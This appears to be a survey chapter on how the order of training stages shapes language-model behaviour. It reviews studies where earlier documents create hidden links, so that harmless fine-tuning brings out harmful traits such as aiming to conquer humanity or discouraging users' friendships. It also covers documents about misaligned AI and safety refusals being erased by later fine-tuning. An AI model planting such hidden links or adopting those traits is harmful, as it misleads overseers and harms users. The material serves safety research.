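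Kwapong traced the failure to the gradient that remained on the half-learned task. In the version with slow forgetting, this gradient was 94% as large as the new task's, compared with 4–7% for the well-learned tasks. Because it was so large, the new task's steps could directly raise or lower the old task's loss, and this first-order effect obscured the effect of curvature. Very short training towards a disposition, like the SFT runs of Hunter and colleagues, may leave a similarly large gradient, which would make the length of the bracket a poor guide to training order.

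### What optimizer memory changes

The bracket's derivation assumes that each step depends only on the current gradient. Adam and AdamW also use running averages of past gradients. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026) reports that these averages make the effect of order proportional to η instead of η², which is a much larger effect when the learning rate η is small.

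Momentum is the simplest case. The optimizer keeps an average m of the gradients and uses it for each step:

m′ = βm + (1 − β)g

θ′ = θ − ηm′

With β = 0.9, a gradient contributes a tenth of its value immediately and smaller amounts at later steps. By the end of a K-step run, the gradient from step r has a total weight of 1 − β^(K−r+1). In a two-step run, the first gradient therefore has a weight of 0.19 and the second only 0.10, because the run ends before most of the second gradient's contribution is applied.

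On the quadratic example, plain gradient descent ended at 0.67 for A then B and 0.63 for B then A, because curvature favours the last dataset. With momentum, starting from an empty average, the same orders end at 0.511 and 0.533. A then B now ends closer to A's optimum than B then A does, so optimizer memory favours the first dataset in this short run and reverses the result.

Sweeney measured how the order effect scales with the learning rate in Pythia-1B, a small language model. The fitted exponent was 1.99 for plain gradient descent and 1.00 for momentum, compared with predictions of 2 and 1. It was also near 1 for AdamW. This largely explains why the bracket failed to predict the better order under AdamW, since it leaves out a larger effect that can outweigh the one it measures.

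Optimizer memory may matter less in long training stages. With β = 0.9, only the last few dozen gradients are noticeably underweighted, so the first of two equal stages gains at most the equivalent of about nine steps, however long the stages are. By contrast, the curvature effect initially grows with stage length. The nine-step bound does not fully cover AdamW, which also tracks the squares of the gradients, usually over a much longer period.

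Clearing the optimizer's running averages between stages is a simple precaution. *Process-Tensor Tomography of SGD* (2026) measured how much one training intervention changes the effect of the next in several kinds of image model. The optimizer's stored state caused a consistent dependence on order, and resetting it neutralized that dependence. With a reset, each stage contributes the same first-order change whether it comes first or second, so these changes cancel when the two orders are compared. Curvature can still make the orders differ, but the plain bracket no longer describes that difference because AdamW's steps are not plain gradient steps.

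The order of examples within a stage also adds noise to any comparison. Sweeney fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on two mixtures of mathematics and code, with 25 random shuffles of each. At the highest learning rate, the average losses differed by 0.0013, but shuffling alone produced a standard deviation of 0.0042. A comparison based on one shuffle of each mixture would have favoured the wrong one 44% of the time. By Sweeney's formula, a reliable comparison at those values would need 15.7 × (0.0042 / 0.0013)² shuffles per mixture, or roughly 170. If an experiment trains each order of two dispositions only once, this noise could easily look like an order effect.

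### Predictions on fresh data

A prediction about order is useful only if it holds for data other than the examples used to compute it. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, tested this with LoRA adapters trained on a mixture of five language tasks. They measured the gap between the two orders' endpoints as a share of the total movement. In the quadratic example with plain gradient descent, the endpoints differ by 0.04 after a movement of 0.17, or 24%.

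On the same data, the bracket predicted the gap closely, with a median ratio of measured to predicted gap of 1.002 across seven models. The learning rate at which the gap reached 10% varied by three orders of magnitude across models and task pairs. Within a single model, the relative strength of the bracket differed by up to a factor of 15 between pairs. In 15 of 41 measurements, order already mattered at movements small enough that the effect of a single step was fully predictable. A developer therefore can't assume that two stages are interchangeable just because each is predictable on its own.

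In a harder test, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko computed the bracket from one sample of data, trained in both orders on a second sample and measured the losses on a third. The predicted and actual differences between the endpoints had a median cosine of only 0.043, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same direction. Their success criteria, set in advance, required more than 0.50. When the bracket and the training steps used the same sample, the cosine was 0.9987. With separate samples, the forecasts of the changes in loss were also far worse than a forecast of no change.

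In 73 of the test's 120 cases, the planned learning rate fell outside the permitted range, which makes the overall result invalid under the preregistered rules. The figures come from the other 47 cases. The samples for the bracket and for training were also small, at 60 examples per task. A bracket from thousands of examples might be more stable.

Sweeney's high accuracies are consistent with this failure. The planner needs only the correct sign of one number, while the test on fresh data required the correct direction of a change in millions of weights. Sweeney also used the same batches of examples for both orders, which removes much of the sampling noise.

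Some evidence suggests that part of the bracket carries over to new data. *Commutator Memory* (Sweeney, 2026) translates the bracket into a score for each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, which shows where the two orders should differ most. The 20 highest-scoring items overlapped by 82–99% when Sweeney computed the bracket from different batches or used the measured difference between the trained models instead. Random changes to the weights gave an overlap of 35–49%. A top-20 list is a coarse summary, but the order effect seems to include a stable component as well as noise from the particular batch.

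That component can also reveal the order of training. Sweeney compared the two models with the bracket after one training step on each dataset, and in 92% of cases correctly identified each model's training order. The trace faded with further training. If this also holds for full training stages, the order of two early stages will matter less when a long stage follows them.

### From losses to dispositions

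All of these tests use the bracket to predict losses or differences in weights, not dispositions. A movement that changes the loss as predicted may have little effect on one behaviour and a large effect on another. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko moved three models along the gradients of five tasks and recorded both loss and accuracy. At a distance of 0.01, the loss changed as predicted, but accuracy changed by no more than two percentage points in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and task. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, however, Pythia-410M gained ten points. At a distance of 0.1, its accuracy on those questions was 73% after moving in the direction that lowers the loss and 27% after moving in the opposite direction.

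Sweeney suggests using the method to protect an existing ability by making the loss on that ability the target. The same could work for a disposition such as refusal. A developer could write sample refusals to harmful requests, use the loss on them as the target, and choose the training order that the bracket predicts will keep this loss lower. The developer would then have to train a model in each order, let each one answer new harmful requests in its own words, and check whether the model with the lower loss also refuses more often.

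## How do documents read earlier change what later fine-tuning brings out?

An early training stage can leave a model's behaviour unchanged and still determine the side effects of a later stage. Hahm and colleagues showed this by creating links between pairs of behaviours. Because they knew where each link came from, they could also test whether it worked in both directions.

### Creating a link between two behaviours

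They invented three characters, each with two behaviours:

| Character | First behaviour | Second behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | Prefers owls | Prefers acacia trees |
| Quanquer | Is interested in quantum mechanics and quantum computing | Aims to conquer humanity |
| Ducky | Explains science like a rubber duck | Discourages human friendships |

For each character, Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote 1,000 documents that describe both behaviours, in forms such as encyclopedia entries, news articles and excerpts from novels. Hahm and colleagues mixed these with an equal amount of ordinary web text and trained Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B to predict the text, as in pre-training. They then ran SFT on 1,000 questions and answers that target only the first behaviour. For Ducky, these were basic science questions answered in the voice of a rubber duck.

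The second behaviour appeared in 0% of answers after the documents alone and 0% after the SFT alone, but in 23% to 93% after both stages, depending on the model and the character. A model trained to explain science like a rubber duck began urging users to let their friendships drift away. A model trained to show interest in quantum mechanics began saying its goal was to subjugate humanity. When two other judges, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, rated the same answers, the range was 25% to 93%.

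A spillover matrix for the original model would miss this effect, because the SFT does not influence the second behaviour in that model. Testing the model after it has read the documents would not reveal the effect either. At that point, both behaviours were still at or near zero, scores on mathematics problems had not fallen, and scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, had fallen by at most 2.2 percentage points.

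Perhaps any further fine-tuning would have brought out the second behaviour. To check, Hahm and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on similar behaviours that the documents did not describe:

| Character in the documents | Trained behaviour | Answers showing the second behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | Prefers cats | 0% |
| Acaciawl | Prefers eagles | 9% |
| Quanquer | Is interested in artificial intelligence | 0% |
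| Quanquer | Is interested in chemistry | 10% |
| Ducky | Explains science like Mickey Mouse | 4% |
| Ducky | Explains science like a teacher | 0% |

The model fully learned every alternative behaviour, but the second behaviour never exceeded 10%. In the same model, the second behaviour had reached 49% to 93% after SFT on the character's actual first behaviour.

For Acaciawl, the documents may have taught this selectivity directly. Gemini's instructions for writing them included the rule that anyone who prefers a different animal also prefers a different tree. A model that learns to prefer cats and then does not name the acacia may be following that rule. The instructions for Quanquer and Ducky had no such rule, so their low rates are better evidence that the link is specific.

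### Links between behaviours that never appear together

Two behaviours can become linked even if no document mentions both. For each character, Hahm and colleagues added 1,000 documents that pair the second behaviour with a third. For Ducky, the new documents describe someone who discourages friendships and recommends whisky as a birthday present for classmates. They do not mention rubber ducks or the name Ducky.

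After training on both sets of documents, SFT on the first behaviour also brought out the third. The rates were 100% for Acaciawl, 71% for Quanquer and 64% for Ducky, compared with 0% when either stage was missing. A judge model checked all 8,098 documents and found none that described the first and third behaviours together. A developer who searched the training data for documents about both rubber ducks and whisky would find none, even though the model had learned the connection.

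Acaciawl's perfect score may again reflect explicit rules. The instructions for its new documents made preferring acacias a sign of preferring the city of Gumi, and vice versa. Ducky's documents instead present the whisky recommendation as a result of wanting to damage the user's friendships. Ducky's lower rate of 64% is therefore more informative about links that arise from a description of someone's motives.

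### Finding and removing a hidden link

Prompting alone can expose these links. When Hahm and colleagues used a system prompt to request only the first behaviour, the second appeared in 56% of answers for Acaciawl, 47% for Quanquer and 45% for Ducky. Without the earlier documents, it never appeared. Developers could therefore use prompting as a quick check before fine-tuning, but they should try several wordings, because the rate ranged from 21% to 62% across Quanquer's three prompts.

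Steering towards the first behaviour also brought out the second, in up to 60% of answers for Acaciawl, 90% for Quanquer and 70% for Ducky. These figures overstate the typical effect because they are the best results from many combinations of layer and strength, each tested on only ten answers. But the same search found no effect in the model without the documents.

The two behaviours' steering vectors might simply have overlapped. To rule this out, Hahm and colleagues removed from the first vector the part that pointed in the direction of the second:

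v′ = v₁ − (⟨v₁, v₂⟩ / ‖v₂‖²) v₂

Here v₁ and v₂ are the vectors for the two behaviours. The new vector v′ has no component along v₂, but it still brought out the second behaviour in up to 60% to 80% of answers. One behaviour can therefore bring out another even when the angle between their vectors isn't small, and a developer who checked only the angles could miss a link.

Removing a known link was easier. Hahm and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples of the second behaviour using negative preference optimization, which lowers the probability of a chosen set of answers. Later SFT on the first behaviour still produced it in at least 98% of answers, and the second behaviour no longer appeared. But this method requires knowing which behaviour to suppress, and they present it as a proof of principle.

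### The same link in both directions

Hahm and colleagues also reversed the test. Starting from Qwen3.5-9B after the documents, they trained the second behaviour and measured the first:

| Character | Trained behaviour | Measured behaviour | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | Prefers acacia trees | Prefers owls | 100% |
| Quanquer | Aims to conquer humanity | Is interested in quantum research | 97% |
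| Ducky | Discourages friendships | Explains science like a rubber duck | 0% |

In the original direction, the rates for this model ranged from 49% to 93%. Acaciawl and Quanquer therefore show strong influence in both directions, somewhat stronger in the reverse. For Ducky, the influence ran only from the duck voice to the advice about friendships, even though the documents had attributed both behaviours to the same character.

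The reverse test has fewer controls. Hahm and colleagues report no run that trained the second behaviour without the documents, so the documents may not explain all of the 100% for owls. A model that learns to name a favourite tree may also become more likely to name a favourite animal, and owls may be a popular choice. This matters less for Quanquer, because an answer counted only if it named both quantum mechanics and quantum computing and no other field.

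The model discouraged friendships in 100% of answers after the SFT, so weak training can't explain Ducky's result of zero. Hahm and colleagues suggest that the training answers worked against the duck voice. The answers about friendship were in ordinary prose, so training on 1,000 of them may have taught the model to write plainly. The researchers did not test this explanation separately.

If they are right, the asymmetry arises because every answer has a style, but only some contain an opinion about friendship. Training on duck-like science answers therefore does not determine the model's view of friendship, while training on plainly written advice also trains the model's style. The same could happen with warmth, because every set of training answers has some degree of warmth.

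### Fine-tuning as evidence about a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation for links like these. In this account, a language model learns during pre-training to imitate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional villains and AI systems. Later training narrows down what kind of character answers users as the "Assistant".

The version on the forum LessWrong, *the persona selection model*, describes this as updating a probability distribution. Suppose that h is a hypothesis about the Assistant's character, and that training makes the model give answer y to question x. Then:

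P(h | x, y) ∝ P(h) · P(y | x, h)

Fine-tuning on an answer makes characters who would probably give that answer more likely, and other characters less likely. On this account, the documents in Hahm and colleagues' experiment introduce a character who likes both owls and acacias. The SFT then makes the Assistant more likely to be that character, and therefore more likely to prefer acacias.

The account also fits some older results. Training on insecure code makes a malicious or subversive Assistant more likely, and such a character would also give harmful answers to other questions. Writing insecure code doesn't suggest malice if the user openly asks for it, which would explain why Betley and colleagues found no broad misalignment in that case. Marks and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a model learned from documents that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told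 to act as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though its training had included no examples of this.

Studies of models' internals support the same conclusion. Marks and colleagues describe a study of GPT-4o that found an internal feature that strongly controls emergent misalignment, the broad misalignment that training on insecure code produces. The same feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* found that usable vectors for traits such as "evil" appeared within the first 0.22% of Olmo's pre-training and could still steer the finished assistant. Later training therefore seems to reuse these early representations.

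### Why this account allows one-way influence

Marks and colleagues do not discuss asymmetry, but it follows from the probabilities. Suppose that a model has learned 1,000 equally likely characters. In this invented example, 200 seek power, 20 are spiteful and 16 are both:

| What training reveals about the Assistant | Effect on the other trait | Change in percentage points | Change in log-odds |
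|---|---|---|---|
| It is spiteful | Probability of power-seeking rises from 20% to 80% | +60 | +2.77 |
| It seeks power | Probability of spitefulness rises from 2% to 8% | +6 | +1.45 |

The overlap between the traits is the same in both rows, and each probability is multiplied by four. But spitefulness is rarer, so it is stronger evidence about the character, and training towards it has a larger effect in both units. This might help explain why, in the 24-trait experiment, training for spitefulness shifted reasoning style far more than training for reasoning style shifted spitefulness, though nobody has measured how common these traits are among the characters a model has learned.

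Rarity would also explain Ducky's results. Few characters talk like a rubber duck, so that style is strong evidence for Ducky, whereas discouraging friendships is weak evidence because many manipulative characters do it. But the same reasoning fails for Quanquer. Many fictional villains want to conquer humanity, and most have no special interest in quantum computing, yet training for conquest brought out that interest in 97% of answers.

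The strictest version of the account has an implication for training order. Marks and colleagues call it the "fine-tuning = conditioning" view, meaning that training does nothing except update probabilities on evidence. For two sets of training data D₁ and D₂ that are independent once the character is known, the result is:

P(h | D₁, D₂) ∝ P(h) · P(D₁ | h) · P(D₂ | h)

Under exact updating, swapping the datasets leaves the product unchanged, so there could be strong one-way influence between traits without any order effect. Any real order effect must come from the ways gradient training departs from exact updating, such as curvature, optimizer memory and forgetting. Marks and colleagues themselves consider the strict view somewhat too strong for the evidence.

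Hahm and colleagues always trained on the documents first and the answers second. Reversing the order could directly test whether exact updating is a good approximation. If it is, training on owl answers first and documents about Acaciawl second should also produce a preference for acacias. Nobody seems to have run this experiment.

### Objections to the persona account

In the comments on *the persona selection model*, one reader objected that the account could explain almost any result. The reader argued that most people who write insecure code are careless or badly trained, not malicious, so if training on such code had left models harmless, supporters could have said the Assistant had become an incompetent but well-meaning programmer. An author replied that the training examples insert security holes for no apparent reason, so they don't look like ordinary mistakes. The reader disagreed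 about how unusual the examples were.

The objection is fair for explanations that come after the result, but it applies less to Hahm and colleagues, who derived their hypothesis partly from the persona account and then tested it. Another commenter had proposed a similar experiment, with documents about an assistant called John who likes football, Renaissance art and the beach. They expected that training the model to like the beach would also make it more likely to express John's other preferences. The prediction came before the test, and links of this kind did appear.

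In the 24-trait experiment, the side effects of raising a trait depended on the training method, which is harder to reconcile with a strong version of the persona account. If the target trait alone determined which character the model adopted, SFT and GRPO should have had more similar side effects. Hunter and colleagues conclude that the account is "directionally correct" but "far from exhaustive".

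However, the account as Marks and colleagues state it depends on the actual training answers. Hunter and colleagues' SFT and GRPO runs learned from different answers, which can show the same trait and still suggest different characters. The result therefore rules out a simple rule that each trait corresponds to one persona, but not a version in which every detail of an answer counts as evidence. That version is more plausible but harder to use, because a developer would have to know what all those details suggest to the model.

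### Placing documents before fine-tuning on purpose

Developers can use the same mechanism to make later training generalize better. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) train a model on documents that describe its desired behaviour. They do this in midtraining, a stage between the main part of pre-training and fine-tuning. According to Hahm and colleagues, these documents help the model generalize as intended from later fine-tuning.

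As in the experiments with Ducky and Quanquer, the model reads the documents before fine-tuning, and the risk is the same. A document that describes an assistant as honest and also, in passing, as stubborn might lead the model to link the two traits. Later training for honesty could then bring out stubbornness. Developers should check such documents for traits other than the intended ones.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested a more direct effect of documents. They pre-trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens (words or word fragments), followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One version had most text about AI removed. Two others received extra documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave either well or badly in high-stakes situations. Tice and colleagues then gave the models scenarios with one aligned and one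 misaligned option and recorded how often they chose the misaligned one:

| Pre-training data | Scenarios covered by the extra documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so the ordinary model had only a weak preference for the aligned option. The increase to 51% was small and did not extend to the other scenarios. The documents about aligned AI had a much larger effect, including on scenarios they did not cover.

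The benefit persisted after later training. Tice and colleagues put all the models through the same SFT and DPO, then tested them with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The model trained on documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But such documents did not protect models from becoming broadly misaligned after training on narrow harmful data. They also lowered average scores on capability tests by 2 to 4 points.

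### Early or late in pre-training?

Tice and colleagues compared adding the extra documents throughout pre-training and midtraining, only during midtraining (about the last 9% of training), and only during about the last 1%. Before SFT and DPO, documents added later had larger effects, whether they described aligned or misaligned AI. After SFT and DPO, the model that received documents about aligned AI throughout chose the misaligned option 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model that received them only in the final 1%.

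A gap of two points is small, and each schedule had only one training run. The model given documents throughout was trained on about 5.5 billion tokens of them, eleven times as many as the model given them at the end, so late documents were much more efficient per token. They are also easier to test, because a developer can add them to an existing model without repeating pre-training.

The timing of documents about misaligned AI may matter more. A model that saw them throughout training ended up less misaligned than the ordinary model after the same SFT and DPO, but documents introduced late could cause a lasting increase in misalignment. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to unwanted behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

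In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and varied when safety data first appeared. This data included harmful texts rewritten with explanations of the danger, and harmful requests paired with refusals. Some versions also marked harmful passages with a special token. The safety data started at the beginning, after 20% of training or after 60%, and continued to the end. Before it started, the models saw only text rated as safe. A fourth model saw only safe text throughout.

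Sam and colleagues generated answers in two ways. One was ordinary sampling. The other, SafeBeam, keeps several possible continuations in play and repeatedly discards the half most likely to lead to the marker for harmful text. The best starting point depended on which method they used:

| Test | Safest start with ordinary sampling | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pre-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
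| After instruction and safety training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further fine-tuning on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Attack with an optimized string of text | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

SafeBeam usually worked best when the model had the most time to learn what the marker means, which makes sense because the method relies on the marker. Its results are weaker evidence about the best time to teach refusals.

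As Sam and colleagues acknowledge, models that started earlier also saw more safety data. Starting at 0% left 600 billion tokens of training in which safety data could appear, compared with 240 billion when starting at 60%. The earliest start's wins may come from the larger amount of safety data. The wins for starting at 20% or 60% are more convincing, because those models did better with less of it. Training on ordinary text first may well have helped them.

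### Learning behaviours together or apart

Researchers can repeat pre-training many times with small models. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer network on strings of five symbols. The network saw four examples of a rule, which was to copy either the first or the last symbol, and then had to apply that rule to a new string. In the balanced schedule, each rule made up half of the data throughout. In the staggered schedule, the share of data that used the last-symbol rule fell gradually from 90% to 50%.

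All 100 networks trained on the staggered schedule learned to apply both rules to new strings, compared with 22 of the 100 trained on the balanced schedule. Bruijns and colleagues then trained the successful networks to refuse to apply one rule while still applying the other. The staggered networks rarely refused the wrong one, while the balanced networks often did, especially early in the refusal training.

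The two kinds of network had different internal structures. Bruijns and colleagues replaced the output of the second layer's attention, which moves information between positions in the text, with its average value. They then measured accuracy on both tasks:

| Schedule | Copying the first symbol | Copying the last symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Staggered | 2.1% | 99.1% |
| Balanced | 51.9% | 42.9% |

In the staggered networks, the second task hardly used this component, while in the balanced ones both tasks depended on it. Refusal training changed the components that already performed the tasks, so refusals spread to both tasks when they shared a component.

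Starting with the other rule gave equivalent results, so the benefit seems to come from learning the tasks at different times, whichever comes first. In the earlier erasure examples, by contrast, the final model depended on which disposition came last. The result also suggests that training two dispositions together could make them harder to change separately later, though nobody has tested this with dispositions in a large model.

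In a second experiment, the networks learned short profiles of people, which were supposed to follow rules such as "Bob must be a builder." The staggered schedule raised the share of rule-breaking profiles from 5% to 80%, while the balanced schedule kept it at 40%, so both groups saw about the same number in total. Bruijns and colleagues then fine-tuned both groups on correct profiles only. In free writing, both groups almost never broke the rules. But when prompts tested a particular rule, the staggered networks gave less probability to wrong answers than the balanced ones did. Tests of ordinary output would have missed this difference, as they would have in Hahm and colleagues' experiments.

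### Where the timing studies disagree

| Study | Schedules compared | Equal amounts of data? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | Throughout, last 9% or last 1% | No, eleven times more when throughout | Late documents were nearly as good after SFT and DPO |
| Sam and colleagues | Start at 0%, 20% or 60%, or never | No, more with an earlier start | Depends on how the model generates answers |
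| Bruijns and colleagues, copying | Staggered or balanced | No, 70:30 on average against 50:50 | Staggered was better |
| Bruijns and colleagues, profiles | Rule-breaking mostly late or evenly spread | Approximately | Rule-breaking late was better |

The findings conflict most clearly on bad examples that come late. These could do lasting harm in Tice and colleagues' models, but Bruijns and colleagues' networks followed the rules more reliably when most of the rule-breaking came late. The later fine-tuning may explain the difference. Bruijns and colleagues corrected exactly the rules that the bad examples had broken. Tice and colleagues' safety data mostly covered misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while their bad examples were documents describing deception and power-seeking. Late bad examples may therefore be harmless only if the next stage corrects the same behaviour.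 Scale could also explain the difference, since Bruijns and colleagues trained small networks on artificial rules, while Tice and colleagues trained language models with billions of parameters.

Tice and colleagues' results favour adding documents late because it costs less, while Sam and colleagues recommend starting early. The two conflict less than they seem to, because Sam and colleagues' latest start still left 40% of pre-training for safety data, and they tested nothing as late as the final 1%. In both studies, the early schedules also continued to the end of pre-training, so neither shows how much early data contributes on its own.

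A fairer test would give every model the same 500 million tokens of documents, in either the first or the last tenth of pre-training, and then fine-tune them all the same way. It should also include training on a harmless behaviour that the documents pair with a harmful one, as in Ducky's case. This would show whether early documents create weaker hidden links than late ones, and which schedule makes the model safer at first.

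## Should safety training come before or after capability training?

Safety training usually survives better when it comes last, because later training on other tasks tends to erase it. If it comes earlier, developers can prevent much of this damage by using gentler optimizer settings or including a few safety examples in the later stages.

### The same two tasks in both orders

In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B on pairs of tasks, one capability and one safety, in both orders. The capability tasks were multiple-choice science questions, multiple-choice commonsense questions and yes-or-no commonsense questions. The safety tasks were BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes; ToxiGenQA, which asks whether a statement is toxic; and SaFeRDialogues, which teaches graceful replies to someone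 who objects to an unsafe remark. Each stage took 100 steps of supervised fine-tuning, with three seeds. The datasets had about 2,240 examples each, except SaFeRDialogues, for which the published summary lists 6,306.

In each cell below, the first number is the percentage-point drop in accuracy on the capability task when safety training came second. The second number is the drop on the safety task when capability training came second.

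| | BBQ | ToxiGenQA | SaFeRDialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 1.02 / 43.45 | 0.10 / 6.87 | 0.38 / 3.21 |
| Commonsense questions | 16.87 / 46.85 | −0.05 / 3.98 | −0.03 / 0.84 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 7.37 / 13.52 | 9.29 / 38.05 | −1.00 / 4.36 |

The safety task lost more than the capability task in all nine pairs. For science and BBQ, putting safety last is an easy choice, since the final model scores 43 points higher on BBQ and only 1.5 points lower on science. For commonsense questions and BBQ, putting safety last raises the BBQ score by 47 points but lowers the commonsense score by 18. For commonsense questions and SaFeRDialogues, the order hardly matters.

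Some of these gaps depend on whether forgetting is measured in raw points or as a share of the score above random guessing. Guessing scores about 50% on the yes-or-no questions, and the model had reached only 61%. BBQ training removed 7.4 of those 11 points, or two-thirds. In the opposite order, the model lost 13.5 of its 65 points above guessing on BBQ, or about a fifth. Measured as a share, the model forgot more of the capability task. The contrast between science and BBQ remains after the same adjustment, at 2% against 67%.

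Scores also fell most after training on tasks with a similar answer format. BBQ is multiple-choice, and its scores fell far more after the two multiple-choice tasks than after the yes-or-no task. ToxiGenQA has two possible answers, and its scores fell most after the yes-or-no task. In about half of BBQ's questions, the right answer is that the text gives too little information, which is almost never right in a science quiz. A model that had learned always to pick a definite answer would score about 50% on BBQ, and the two models trained on multiple-choice tasks scored 55% and 51%. They may have stopped admitting when they can't tell, while keeping most of their other habits.

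Accuracy can also fall more for some groups than others, which an average doesn't show. When models were trained on ToxiGenQA and then on a capability task, accuracy fell most for statements about Muslims, whichever capability task was used. In the worst case, one group's accuracy fell 10 points more than the average.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also favours safety last, but for a different reason. It trained models to refuse harmful requests and to decline questions they could not answer. With safety first, the models refused harmful requests well but lost much of their general capability and factual accuracy. With safety last, they kept their capability and accuracy and still learned both kinds of refusal. The comparison was meant to pick a good model for later analysis, so it was not a full test of training order.

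### Sharp minima

Ung and colleagues suggest that safety tasks leave the model in a sharper minimum, a narrow valley of the loss where a small move raises the loss a lot. Let θ_A be the weights after task A, θ_AB the weights after task B as well, and Δθ the difference. At a minimum the gradient is close to zero, so curvature determines how much the loss on A rises:

L_A(θ_AB) − L_A(θ_A) ≈ ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ ≤ ½ ρ(H) ‖Δθ‖²

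H is the Hessian of A's loss, and ρ(H) is the loss's curvature in the direction where it curves most sharply. Doubling that curvature doubles the upper limit on forgetting, and doubling the distance moved quadruples it.

Training on BBQ and ToxiGenQA ended in sharper minima than training on the capability tasks, but training on SaFeRDialogues, the safety task the model forgot least, did not. Curvature explained 85% of the variation in average forgetting across the tasks, though there were only six. Curvature after the first task can't explain why BBQ lost 47 points after one capability task and 14 after another, because the starting minimum was the same. The direction in which the second stage moves the parameters must matter too.

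Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) found some independent support in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, where they added random noise to the weights of a safety-trained Llama model. As they increased the noise, the model's refusals disappeared while its general performance declined only slowly.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report nearly the opposite geometry in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They used refusals as the target answers and measured sharpness with the Fisher information, a substitute for curvature that is computed from products of gradients. Extra safety training made Llama-3.1-8B about a hundred times flatter in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then made the last layer 11.2 times sharper for refusals, but only 1.2 times sharper for science questions. They conclude that harmless fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harmful requests intact but disrupts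 the late step that turns recognition into refusal.

The flattening and resharpening are weak evidence about the cause, because they may partly result from the model gaining and losing refusals. Gradients on refusals shrink as the model learns to give those refusals and grow when it stops. Copying the last layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing, but those activations almost completely determine the next word, so this would probably happen wherever the damage was. Starting the answer with "I'm sorry" cut harmful compliance from 59.6% to 2.1% in one damaged model, with no retraining, which is better evidence that the model still recognizes harmful requests.

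### Why orthogonal updates do not stay harmless

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety training is only temporarily protected from ordinary fine-tuning. If only a few directions in weight space affect safety, fine-tuning should at first change the weights very little along them, because two unrelated directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost always nearly orthogonal.

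Suppose a model has two weights, x, which helps with the new task, and y, which controls refusal. Both start at zero, and the new task's loss is −x + cxy. The initial gradient is (−1, 0), so the first step changes only x and looks safe. After training for a time t, x has grown to about t, the gradient for y is about ct, and y has drifted by about −ct²/2. If the safety loss is ½λy², this drift raises it by about λc²t⁴/8, so doubling the training time makes the increase about 16 times as large.

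The drift comes from the curvature of the new task's loss, the same kind of term that appears in the Lie bracket. Springer and colleagues prove that, early in training, safety loss grows at least this fast if such a coupling exists, the starting model is optimal for safety, and training follows a smooth path of plain gradient descent. The proof doesn't show how common the coupling is.

Their experiments test the related claim that fine-tuning does more harm when the total weight change lies in safety-sensitive directions. This overlap mostly separated harmful from harmless datasets when they trained all the weights, but not when they used LoRA. Measuring the overlap also can't show whether curvature steered the weights in those directions. Fine-tuning didn't always cause damage. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, Llama-3.2-3B scored 1.11 before LoRA training on 100 mathematics problems and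 1.10 afterward.

A developer can't conclude that a fine-tuning run is safe just because its first update is orthogonal to the safety-sensitive directions. Removing the y component from every step would work in the two-weight example, but in a real model the sensitive directions can rotate during training, so the developer would have to keep recomputing them.

### The order of the tasks that come afterwards

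Many models reach their users with safety training already done, and the users then add several skills in sequence. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on code, German summaries and science questions in all six orders. They used LoRA and 5,000 harmless examples per task. They then measured how many of 240 harmful requests each model complied with:

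| Last task | Mistral (52.1% at the start) | Llama (5.8% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 76.2%, 74.6% | 43.3%, 52.1% |
| German summaries | 73.8%, 62.5% | 33.8%, 27.9% |
| Code | 57.9%, 67.1% | 19.6%, 24.6% |

Each cell gives the two orders that end with that task. Every order left the model less safe, but Llama's final rate varied from 19.6% to 52.1%. Across three seeds of one order, the standard deviation was 1.3 points for Mistral and 2.5 for Llama, so noise can't easily explain that range. A second seed on Mistral gave the same ranking of last tasks.

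The last training task can dominate earlier ones, as it did with code. Code training raised Llama's harmful compliance rate from 5.8% to 30.4% when it came first, but lowered it from 38.8% to 24.6% in one of the orders where it came last. Regardless of the starting rate, Llama ended between about 20% and 30% after code training, and Mistral between 58% and 67%. Code training seems to pull each model towards a particular level of compliance, partly overwriting the effects of earlier tasks. A spillover matrix would not show this reversal, because code training only raised harmful compliance in the original model.

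### Replay and distillation

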